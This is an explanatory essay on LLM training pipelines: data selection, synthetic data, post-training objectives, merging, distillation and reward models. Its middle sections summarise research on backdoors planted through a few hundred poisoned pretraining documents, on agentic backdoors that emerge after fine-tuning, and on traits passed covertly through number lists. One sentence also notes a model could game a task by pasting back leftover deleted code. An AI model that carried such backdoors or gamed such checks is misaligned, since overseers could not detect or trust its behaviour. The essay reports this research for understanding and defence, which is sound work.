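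The tokenizer also depends on selected text. The K2 Team built its tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining frequent neighbouring pairs into new tokens, so the choice of text determines which words become single tokens. The team used about 25 GB of text, including 5.9 GB of Arabic so that the tokenizer would handle Arabic well. The first version was less efficient than other tokenizers on Python and JSON, a format for structured data, so the team added more of both.

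Reflection finally compiles everything into sequences of 16,384 tokens, in the exact order of training, with a record of which document each stretch came from. The training loop can stay short because it only has to read the next sequence. Other programs have already done the sampling, mixing and shuffling.

### An experiment that changed only the data

Researchers can measure the effect of data selection if they hold everything else fixed. DataComp-LM, a public project from 2024, popularized this kind of test by fixing the training code and letting participants change only the text. Reflection used DataComp-LM's quality classifier as the baseline for its own experiment.

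The study used each classifier to sort the same English web text into tiers. It then applied one schedule, which repeats better tiers more often, and trained a series of models of increasing size on each result. Only the ranking of the pages differed, since the models, training code, pool of text, average number of repeats and total number of tokens were the same.

To turn a difference in loss into something more meaningful, Reflection fitted a curve $L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^b + c$ to the baseline models, where $C$ is the amount of computation. If a model with the new data reaches loss $L$ using computation $C$, its compute efficiency is

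$$\text{CE} = \frac{L_{\text{base}}^{-1}(L)}{C}$$

The numerator is the computation the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. Reflection's classifier averaged 1.35 over the series on general web text, so the baseline would have needed 35% more computation. The team treats changes below 5% as possible noise. Repeating the better tiers more often, instead of sampling evenly from all the tiers the team kept, added roughly another 10%.

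The same team built the classifier, chose the validation text and reported the result, and its test models were much smaller than Beam. Still, the design isolates the effect of the data better than most comparisons between published models, which differ in many ways at once.

This counts as efficiency in Karpathy's broad sense, but Reflection achieved it by giving the model different pages to learn from. The whole improvement came from the weights of a small network. Those weights depended on labels from a larger network, and the labels depended on a prompt a person wrote. None of this would appear as a change in the training loop.

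### How another model writes the training text

Besides filtering existing pages, developers increasingly have other models write training text. SmolLM2, an earlier Hugging Face model, used synthetic textbooks for 4% of a one-trillion-token training stage, according to the survey by Mo and colleagues. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training.

Some of the added text does not come from a language model. The K2 Team appended questions to its best web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and used a program to compute the answers. *K2-Horizon* calls these answers exact by construction. That is true for letter counts, but for questions about the most frequent verbs or people, the program relies on spaCy, a language-processing library that recognises verbs and names with a small trained model.

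The team's programming exercises show how a generation pipeline works on a large scale:

1. The team collected 1,304 implementations of standard algorithms from two public code collections. For each exercise, software pairs one of them with 20 to 30 lines from a real Python file, to suggest a setting and a style.
2. Software adds randomly chosen requirements, such as the difficulty, one of 90 fields of application, and whether the request should be vague or precise. There are 50.3 million combinations, or about 66 billion when multiplied by the algorithms.
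3. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, writes an exercise to fit. Five passes over 57 million Python files produced 259 million exercises, after the team discarded any that broke off early or ran past 7,500 tokens.
4. The same model solves the exercises and writes out its reasoning. About 11% of solutions use up their 32,000-token limit. The team also rejects solutions with stray formatting markers.
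5. Solutions of up to 15,500 tokens go into pre-training, which gave 100.7 million documents and 761 billion tokens. The team saved most of the longer ones for mid-training.

Nobody ran the programs to see whether they worked. The K2 Team defends this by treating a document as a collection of separate predictions. If a long solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", one token is wrong, but the model can still learn something from the thousands around it, so rejecting the whole document would waste good text and reduce variety.

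This makes sense for scattered mistakes. It is less convincing for mistakes that the generator makes every time, because those don't average out over 100 million of its documents. The team found and removed one harmless example, a good-luck wish to the reader that ended 73% of GPT-OSS-120B's exercises, often with a rocket emoji. A consistent error about how a programming function works would be much harder to spot, and a search for repeated phrases probably wouldn't find it.

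Rejection rules can have side effects too. In the team's mathematics data, questions about prime numbers and prime factors make up 4% of the problems but 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that went over the length limit. The limit therefore removed much of the material on one subject, which the team discovered only when it looked at the longest answers.

The K2 Team didn't compare its mathematics solutions with reference answers. It did use a program to check responses to requests such as writing an essay with a set number of paragraphs, and kept only the responses that met every requirement. Reflection goes further with Beam's mid-training data. Its pipelines compare generated examples with known answers, run code, or use other models to judge the examples, then repair or discard those that fail. Reflection also divides the work among many models so that no single model's habits dominate, but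 this makes the new model depend on more earlier models.

### Whether the earlier models belong to the definition

If a generator wrote part of the training text, then a full account of the new model has to include the generator. Let $\theta_n$ be the new model's weights, $D_n$ the text that people wrote and $S_n$ the synthetic text. Let $P_n$ stand for the prompts, seed material, random choices and filters. Then

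$$S_n = G(\theta_{n-1}, P_n), \qquad \theta_n = T(D_n, S_n)$$

where $G$ is the generation process and $T$ is training. The earlier weights $\theta_{n-1}$ came from training as well, on $D_{n-1}$ and perhaps on synthetic text from a still earlier model. Anyone who wanted to rebuild everything would have to go back until they reached a model with no synthetic text in its data. With several generators, the line of descent becomes a family tree.

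An outsider can't trace the K2 models' training text back very far. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, and OpenAI has not published the text on which it trained GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3's developers also used synthetic text, according to Mo and colleagues. The K2 Team also took public web collections from Nvidia, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from them were synthetic.

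Storing the generated text would remove the need to keep the generator. In the equations, $\theta_{n-1}$ affects $\theta_n$ only through $S_n$, so training on a stored copy of $S_n$ would give the same result. The classifiers aren't needed either if the developer stores the pages they selected. This is practical. The K2 Team has released the roughly 16 terabytes of mostly synthetic text that it built itself, and Reflection freezes the whole training sequence before training starts.

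The reply is right about what fixes the weights. Repeating a training run on text that GPT-OSS-120B has already written doesn't require GPT-OSS-120B's own training data. That model's training history matters only for producing the text again or producing a different batch in the same way.

Storing the text helps a reviewer less, because the stored text doesn't show what the filters removed. A reviewer who didn't know about the length limit would have little reason to ask why long arguments about prime numbers were rare. Knowing which model wrote the text also helps the reviewer look for that model's known faults, which may have carried over. Two lines of experiments suggest that reading the stored text can't reveal every important property, so the reviewer also needs to know how it was made. A very small part of the data can have a large effect, and text can carry information that isn't apparent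 in its content.

### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in pre-training text to create a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents placed at random in the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and twice as much ordinary text. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in total.

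The planted documents were meant to make a model write nonsense after a particular phrase. With 250 of them, models of every size did this and wrote normally when the phrase was absent, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Researchers in earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

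A formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how complex models learn, suggests why the number might matter more than the percentage. It concerns an ideal learner that weighs total loss against complexity. For a possible solution with average loss $\ell$ over $n$ samples, the learner minimises approximately

$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

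where $\lambda$ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose that adding a backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged and saves an amount $g$ on each of $k$ planted documents, but raises the complexity by $\Delta\lambda$. The learner will prefer to have the backdoor when

$$k g > \Delta\lambda \, \ln n$$

Adding ordinary text raises only the right-hand side, and only logarithmically. The largest dataset in the experiment, at 260 billion tokens, is 43 times the size of the smallest, at 6 billion, but $\ln n$ rises only from 22.5 to 26.3, so the number of documents needed would rise by about 17%. Real models don't learn the way this ideal learner does, and $\Delta\lambda$ could change with model size, so the calculation makes the result less surprising but doesn't prove its cause.

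The figure of 250 counts documents that Souly and colleagues put directly into the training batches. An attacker who published pages on the web would also have to get them past filters like Reflection's, and a quality classifier ought to be good at rejecting nonsense. More subtle text might pass more easily, but the researchers tried only simple behaviours in pre-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor, and they didn't test whether any backdoor would survive a realistic post-training process. Their largest model was far smaller than Beam or the K2 flagship.

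Later work complicates the picture. In *A Solvable Theory*, the damage to a model's general ability to predict text does depend on the poisoned share, roughly as a power of it:

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share and $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is compatible with the fixed number, because a backdoor can work perfectly on its trigger phrase without harming anything else, so measuring average quality is a poor way to detect a backdoor.

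Post-training can weaken the effects of poisoned pretraining text, but it may also bring them out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planted public comments that made models favour one thing over another. After fine-tuning on instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to trigger harmful actions. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a 4-billion-weight model hardly ever showed the behaviour after pretraining, even when given 32 attempts. It did so in 22.5% of cases after fine-tuning, and still in 20% after reinforcement learning. That result comes from one training run, but it suggests that testing a model before post-training may not be enough to find a backdoor.

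### A trait hidden in numbers

Training text can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike planted documents, it contains nothing that a reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, "subliminal learning", in 2025. In their experiment, a teacher model is told that it loves cats, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student, another copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the teacher's instructions. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

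The numbers are related to cats, because liking cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher prefers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the effect disappeared when the student ignored the tokens where its predictions would have differed from the teacher's. The student seems to learn the number preferences through weight changes that also make it favour cats.

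Nief and colleagues found that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. Their students, like the open-weight models in the original work, used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the shorter side of the long, thin tables $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

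One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and, after training, in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, leaving them out of the test reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

The teacher and student also seem to need a common origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences failed to transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a problem for K2 pre-training, which changed all the weights and used text from other developers' models. The risk is greater for a company that uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on the output of another copy of the same model.

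Other follow-ups suggest that the effect isn't limited to number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task, all with LoRA and the same Qwen model, and proposes a way to detect and prevent it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student often picked up related traits as well as the intended one. That study included a Llama 3.1 model, a type in which Nief and colleagues had seen no effect, so it isn't yet clear which models are susceptible.

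Given the original model and the training settings, the stored numbers would be enough to reproduce any of these students. But a reviewer who read every number would find nothing about cats or wolves. To suspect the trait, the reviewer would have to know which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it was given, or test the student afterwards.

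## Post-training in many stages

The student models that came to prefer wolves did so during fine-tuning, which is only one of the stages of post-training. Having so many stages may seem to count against the idea that the training program is short, though Karpathy's argument that the same loop runs again is strongest here, because the formulas for the main methods differ by only a few symbols.

### Three objectives and one update

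In fine-tuning, the developer has a request $x$ and an answer $y$ that a person or another model has written. The loss is

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before the token $y_t$, $T$ is the set of positions that count towards the loss, and $|T|$ is its size. This is the pre-training loss, except that $T$ usually leaves out the request, so that the model learns to answer requests instead of writing them.

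Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same request, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

The probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$ come from a frozen copy of the model, saved at the start of the stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start the two models assign the same probabilities, so $z$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer while halving that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63.

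Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method in which each rollout's score counts relative to its group. In the version that *K2-Horizon* describes, the model makes $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at a task $x$, and the loss for that task is

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} \rho_{i,t}\, A_i \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

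$T_i$ contains only the positions of tokens that the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the output of its tools. $A_i$ is that relative score, called the advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the capped correction for differences between the generating and training engines, and the software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. If $\rho$ and $A$ were both 1 and a person had written the rollouts, this formula would be the fine-tuning loss averaged over $G$ demonstrations.

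All three methods take the gradient of $\log p_\theta$ for some text, multiply it by a weight and move in that direction. Leaving aside the averaging, they compare as follows:

| Method | Text the model learns from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A demonstration | 1 |
| DPO | A better and a worse answer | $\beta(1-\sigma(z))$ for the better answer, and minus that for the worse one |
| GRPO | The model's own rollouts | $\rho A$, which is negative for rollouts below the group's average |

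*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) scores a rollout that changes existing software by the fraction of the requested checks it passes, or zero if it breaks anything that already worked. GRPO converts such scores into advantages by subtracting the mean score of the task's rollouts and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts on a task with 12 checks have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.395. A rollout that passes 9 checks and breaks nothing scores 0.75, so its advantage is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.395, or 0.63.

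| Rollout | Checks passed | Broke existing software | Score | Advantage | Advantage with an all-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | No | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.73 |
| B | 9 | No | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.58 |
| C | 3 | No | 0.25 | −0.63 | −0.58 |
| D | 12 | Yes | 0 | −1.26 | −0.58 |

Partial credit makes rollout B more probable, while an all-or-nothing score would make it less probable, just like the rollout that broke the software. All-or-nothing scores also give every rollout in many groups the same score, which leaves nothing to compare. If each of a group's $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $q$, this happens with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, it happens in 66% of groups of eight but only about 0.1% of groups of 128, the largest size the K2 Team used.

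The averaging method also changes how much each token counts. Suppose rollout A is 20,000 tokens long and rollout B is 5,000. The K2 formula divides by each rollout's length, so a token in B gets twice the weight of a token in A, even though A has the higher advantage. Some developers instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives a token in A twice the weight of one in B.

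Such changes take only a line or two of code. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) lists about a dozen that researchers proposed for GRPO. Raschka reports that after he adopted some of them, bad updates no longer ruined his training runs and he no longer had to reload checkpoints periodically. The method stays short even with these changes, but knowing its basic formula isn't enough to know how a particular developer's version behaves.

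### From three steps to many specialists

The formulas have changed less than the sequence in which developers use them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which took three steps. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on demonstrations by people, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers.

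By 2024, developers of open models had documented longer recipes. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, fine-tuned on those picks, and then applied DPO. The Tülu 3 recipe used fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training for its R1 model, alternating two rounds of fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning.

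In 2026, many developers trained several copies of a model as specialists in different subjects and then combined them into one. Lambert and Timbers trace one way of doing this to MiMo Flash v2, which had about six specialists, while DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Nvidia went through the whole process twice. Other developers still train one model on one kind of task after another. GLM-5, for example, was trained first on reasoning, then on tasks with tools, and then on general tasks.

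Lambert and Timbers say the change happened because mixing mathematics, code and tool use in a single run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and because separate teams can train specialists at the same time. The K2 Team gives similar reasons and adds that teams could use different clusters and choose their own settings. The number of stages therefore depends partly on how a company divides its staff and machines, which a reader could not infer from the update rule.

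### How the K2 Team trained its flagship

The K2 Team started five experts from the same mid-trained model. One learned to search the web, another to produce documents and spreadsheets from office files, and a third to use tools that read and change a database, sometimes while talking to a simulated customer. The remaining two covered scientific reasoning and following instructions, including saying "I don't know" when appropriate. (These are complete copies of the model, unrelated to the small networks inside a layer that are also called experts.)

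The runs used the same loss but different settings. *K2-Horizon* reports between 8 and 128 rollouts per task, and a peak learning rate five times as high for the search expert as for the tool-use expert. The office-work expert trained on 5,600 tasks, the reasoning expert on 7,500 and the instruction expert on 15,000.

The office-work expert improved the most. Its average score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, and the share of rollouts with malformed or invented tool calls fell from 32.2% to 0.10%, mostly within 30 steps. The success rate for a single rollout rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the rate of at least one success in 32 rollouts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from succeeding more reliably at tasks the model could already sometimes do, though it also solved some that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts.

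The search expert's result is less clear. Its average score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average excludes rollouts that ran past the length limit, which became more common during training. If those rollouts are counted as failures, the score only rose from 47.6% to 47.9%. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the expert did improve on the original model, scoring 62.5 against 59.2.

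The team then merged the five sets of weights. For most of the weights it used a method called RAM. Let $W_{0,j}$ be weight $j$ in the original model, $\tau_{i,j}$ the amount by which expert $i$ changed it, and $S_j$ the experts that changed it by more than 0.00001. If at least one did, the merged weight is

$$W_j = W_{0,j} + \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_{i,j}$$

If only one of five experts changed a weight, by 0.002, the merged model keeps the change of 0.002. A plain average over all five would reduce it to 0.0004. If two experts changed the weight, by 0.002 and 0.004, the merged model uses the average of those two changes, 0.003.

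All the experts had changed the tables of weights that process every token, such as those for attention, so the team needed another method for these tables. Each table is equivalent to a set of directions, each with a strength. The team kept the original strengths and combined the experts' changes to the directions.

Merging took a few minutes and used no training text or gradients. It is a separate step from the training loop, though just as easy to write down. The merged model did better than one might expect from a compromise between experts. On BrowseComp it scored 68.1, above the search expert. On a test of customer service at a bank, it scored 19.5, below the tool-use expert's 24.0 but well above the original model's 11.0. It also improved from 37.8 to 46.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for which the team had trained no expert.

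The team tested the merged model and found remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs AI agents. To address these, it fine-tuned the model on text generated mainly by two other developers' models. The model trained first on 280 billion tokens of recorded work, including failed attempts, and then on 50 billion that repeated only the successful attempts, with a falling learning rate. The total of 330 billion tokens is close to the 400 billion on which Gensyn's team trained Open-1B from scratch. The fine-tuning took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for the earlier reinforcement learning.

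### The smaller K2 models

The same team used several other sequences for the rest of the family:

| Weights | Stages after mid-training |
|---|---|
| 375 billion | Five experts in parallel; merging; fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens |
| 36 billion and 32 billion | Fine-tuning on 270 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning |
| 7 billion and 3.7 billion | Experts, with the coding expert starting from a model already trained on mathematics; merging; fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens; a short stage against repetitive loops |
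| 0.9 billion | Mathematics, coding, mathematics again and coding again; two more experts in parallel; merging; distillation from several teachers |

Some of these steps were added to fix problems. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to a later mid-training checkpoint of the smallest model, the result was entropy collapse. The model put nearly all its probability on a few continuations, so its rollouts became too similar for the method to learn much by comparing them, and performance fell. The team found that it could improve the model's mathematics again after a stage of coding, so it alternated between the two subjects.

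The 7-billion and 3.7-billion-weight models had a different problem. During long tasks, they sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space. The team collected examples of these loops, paired the token that continued each loop with a better alternative, and trained the models to prefer the alternative. This removed nearly all the loops and left scores on standard benchmarks about the same. The team learned that this stage was necessary only after seeing its own models fail. A defender of the short program can still fairly call the stage another small variation, because the method is related to DPO.

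### Beam's long run and its two teachers

Reflection divided Beam's post-training between only two expert models. It trained an agentic expert to reason, program, search and carry out long tasks with tools, and an alignment expert to be safe, accurate and helpful in conversation. Each went through a short stage of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The agentic expert's reinforcement learning was the four-week run on about 10,500 GPUs.

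At the run's largest configuration, 1,920 GPUs updated the weights and 8,576, more than four fifths of the total, generated text for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a median rollout time of about 12 minutes, but around 2% of rollouts took more than an hour, and in one training step out of five, at least one rollout had taken over six hours. If the trainer had waited for every rollout in a batch, most of the GPUs would have spent long periods idle. Reflection instead used asynchronous training, in which the model keeps generating rollouts while the trainer learns from those that have finished. As a result, the average token came from weights five updates old.

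According to the report's summary, the run generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. In the infrastructure section, the twelve production jobs account for more than 80 million, and the total passes 100 million only when trial runs and distillation are included. The experiment was large by either count, but the update rule took up very little of its code or hardware.

To combine the experts, Reflection used on-policy distillation. A third copy of the model, the student, makes its own rollouts. For each token of a rollout, one of the experts acts as teacher by calculating the probabilities that it would have given to every possible next token. The loss at that position measures how far the student's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the teacher's, $p_T$:

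$$D = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v) \log \frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over all the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D$ is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D$ is 0.51. The gradient has the same form as before, with a weight of $p_\theta(v)\log(p_T(v)/p_\theta(v))$ on each token, which is 0.29 for the first token and −0.80 for the second. GRPO gives one score to a whole rollout, while this method gives the student feedback on which tokens to change.

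People decided which expert should teach what. The agentic expert supervised all the mathematics and programming, the alignment expert supervised all the safety tasks, and software chose between the two experts at random for instructions and long documents. The student had already learned from both experts' written answers, which brought its abilities close to theirs but not equal to them.

The finished model performs about as well as its teachers. Reflection reports that it scored 40.2% on DeepSWE, a test of adding new features to existing software, compared with 43.4% for the agentic expert. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it scored 79.3% and the alignment expert scored 77.3%. Reflection also checked whether the finished model behaved like two separate models depending on the style of the request. It could still solve hard problems posed in ordinary conversation, but it sometimes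 ignored a small change to the prompt, such as a different output format, when the request resembled the agentic expert's tasks.

### Tasks and environments

All these runs need tasks for the model to attempt, in an environment that responds to its actions. For Beam, a typical programming task consists of a repository from before a change, a description of the change, a reference solution, a verifier, and a container image, which packages the repository with all the software it needs. Reflection had AI agents build many of these tasks from real changes to public projects. It ran each verifier with and without the reference solution, and kept the task only if the check failed without the solution and passed with it.

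For another group of tasks, an agent removed a feature from working software and the model had to restore it. Reflection searched the images for these tasks for leftover copies of the deleted code, since a model that found one could paste it back. For command-line tasks, the reference solution had to earn full marks on all five runs, and doing nothing had to earn zero every time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several million candidate tasks, of which Reflection kept nearly one million. The general tool-use tasks offer 1,107 tools, with an average of 62 per task. The sandboxes ran on more than 20 clusters in two companies' clouds. The K2 Team's search expert could use live web search or a local collection of 26 million Wikipedia passages. About 84% of the tokens in its rollouts came from these tools, and that text affects everything the model writes afterwards.

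Small details can make a task impossible or teach the wrong lesson. A time limit that suits a program in C++ may be too short for the same method in Python. Reflection therefore timed reference solutions in Python, and allowed Python in only 70% of its competitive programming tasks. The K2 Team changed the names of tools and their settings from task to task so that its search expert would not depend on one set of names. It kept the names the same within each group of rollouts so that no rollout could score higher just because its tool names were easier to understand.

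The right set of tasks also depends on the model. The K2 Team ran the mid-trained flagship eight times on each candidate reasoning task and removed those it solved at least seven times. For Beam, the share of competitive programming problems that the model could reliably solve rose from about 10% to about 70% during training, so by the end, further training on many of them would have improved it little. A developer could start from the same full collection for another model, but might have to choose different tasks from it.

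Mehta and colleagues tested how much a carefully made set of tasks could improve a model with a simple training recipe. They trained a small LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning alone on Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. They generated rollouts and trained with the same open-source libraries as the K2 Team. They made one pass through 1,700 expert-written tasks with eight rollouts each, or about 14,000 rollouts, compared with Beam's 80 million or more. The model improved on all six benchmarks they used. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on a version of Terminal-Bench.

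Those are large gains from a short run. But the study comes from Surge AI, which built the tasks, and the researchers ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. They also didn't train a comparison model on other tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the quality of Surge's. Still, the results show that once the libraries exist, a team can noticeably change a very large model without a complicated sequence of stages.

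### What the configuration would have to contain

A defender of the short program could reasonably describe this method as one loop plus a configuration file. The file would list the stages in order, with the starting checkpoint, data, objective and learning rate for each. Adding DPO, merging and distillation to nanochat would not make it enormously longer.

The file would be short only because it referred to things stored elsewhere. One line could name Beam's agentic expert as a teacher, but that expert has as many weights as Beam, takes up about a terabyte, and required the four-week run to produce. Another line could name the task collection, which contains nearly a million tasks with their images and verifiers. The verifiers are programs that contribute to the score, so they are part of the code that affects the weights, even if they are called data.

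The choice of stages also involved small decisions that, like the K2 Team's rollbacks, nobody could work out from the loop. Developers made these decisions by running experiments. Reflection's account of just the alignment expert draws on 318 post-training runs.

### Whether the order of stages matters

Stages may not be independent, so a reviewer may not be able to examine each one separately. Suppose a weight starts at 0, a mathematics stage moves it halfway to 1, and a writing stage moves it halfway to −1. The weight goes to 0.5 and then −0.25 if mathematics comes first, but to −0.5 and then 0.25 if writing comes first. The order matters because both stages change the same weight, and the later one has more influence. Merging avoids this problem for stages that developers can run in parallel, since every expert starts from the same weights and an average doesn't depend on the order of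 its terms.

Evidence from real models is mixed. The agentic expert trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of its long run, and then only on software engineering until 65%. According to Reflection, its scores on the subjects left out of each phase held up. Its BrowseComp score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. But these subjects all reward careful reasoning, so they may conflict less than others. Reflection trained a separate model for safety and conversation.

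A direct test of stage order would run the same stages in two different orders and compare the results. The K2 Team comes closest, reporting that starting its coding experts for small models from a model trained on mathematics "worked better" than starting them from the mid-trained model. It gives no scores, and the alternative skipped the mathematics stage instead of changing the order.

Reinforcement learning does give a reason for putting fine-tuning first. It can only reward things the model already does at least occasionally. Reflection describes the effect with an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of rollouts and its scores are $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds $\ell = \log(\pi/(1-\pi))$ change at a rate of about

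$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} \approx 2 c\, g\, \pi (1-\pi)$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. The rate is 25 times higher for a behaviour that appears in half of all rollouts than for one that appears in 1%. A related equation for the scores themselves, with $c$ estimated from a single run, predicted the gains across the 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Beam's alignment expert, for example, at first rarely declined to answer when it lacked the knowledge. Reflection added fine-tuning examples in which about two thirds of the responses declined to answer, then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to decline. If reinforcement learning had come first, there would have been very few of these responses to reward.

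The most informative experiment changed an earlier stage and kept the later one the same. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning conversations to be shorter and less formulaic. The resulting model did only as well as the old one in the team's own conversation tests, but its scores rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. A reviewer could not have predicted this difference from the earlier test scores or the reinforcement learning code.

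## Reward models, automated graders and human raters

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, and Beam's long run needed more than 80 million scores. Reading that many rollouts in four weeks would take over 8,000 people working full time, even at a minute each, so developers automate the scoring. They can train a reward model to predict the scores people would give, use an existing language model as a judge, or write a verifier.

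### From comparisons to a reward model

People are usually more consistent at choosing the better of two answers than at giving each a mark. A reward model turns their choices into marks. It is typically a language model with a different last layer, so it reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley-Terry formula, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games, connects these numbers to the choices:

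$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

To train the reward model, a developer shows it many pairs in which a rater chose $y^+$ over $y^-$ and minimises

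$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$, so DPO can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT in 2022, choosing them partly with a screening test. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. According to OpenAI's paper, two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. If a share $q$ of raters prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 73% agreement corresponds to a $q$ of about 84%. The reward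 model fits that split best when it scores the more popular answer higher by $\ln(q/(1-q))$, or about 1.7.

A single reward model may not be enough. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it made Llama 2 in 2023, according to Lambert and Timbers. When one answer is more helpful but less safe than another, somebody has to decide how much each score should count.

### What the raters contribute

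If 60% of a developer's raters prefer a direct answer to a medical question over one that recommends seeing a doctor, the reward model will learn to score the direct answer about 0.41 higher. If raters from another agency preferred the direct answer only 40% of the time, the difference would be −0.41, and the same code would train the model to recommend seeing a doctor.

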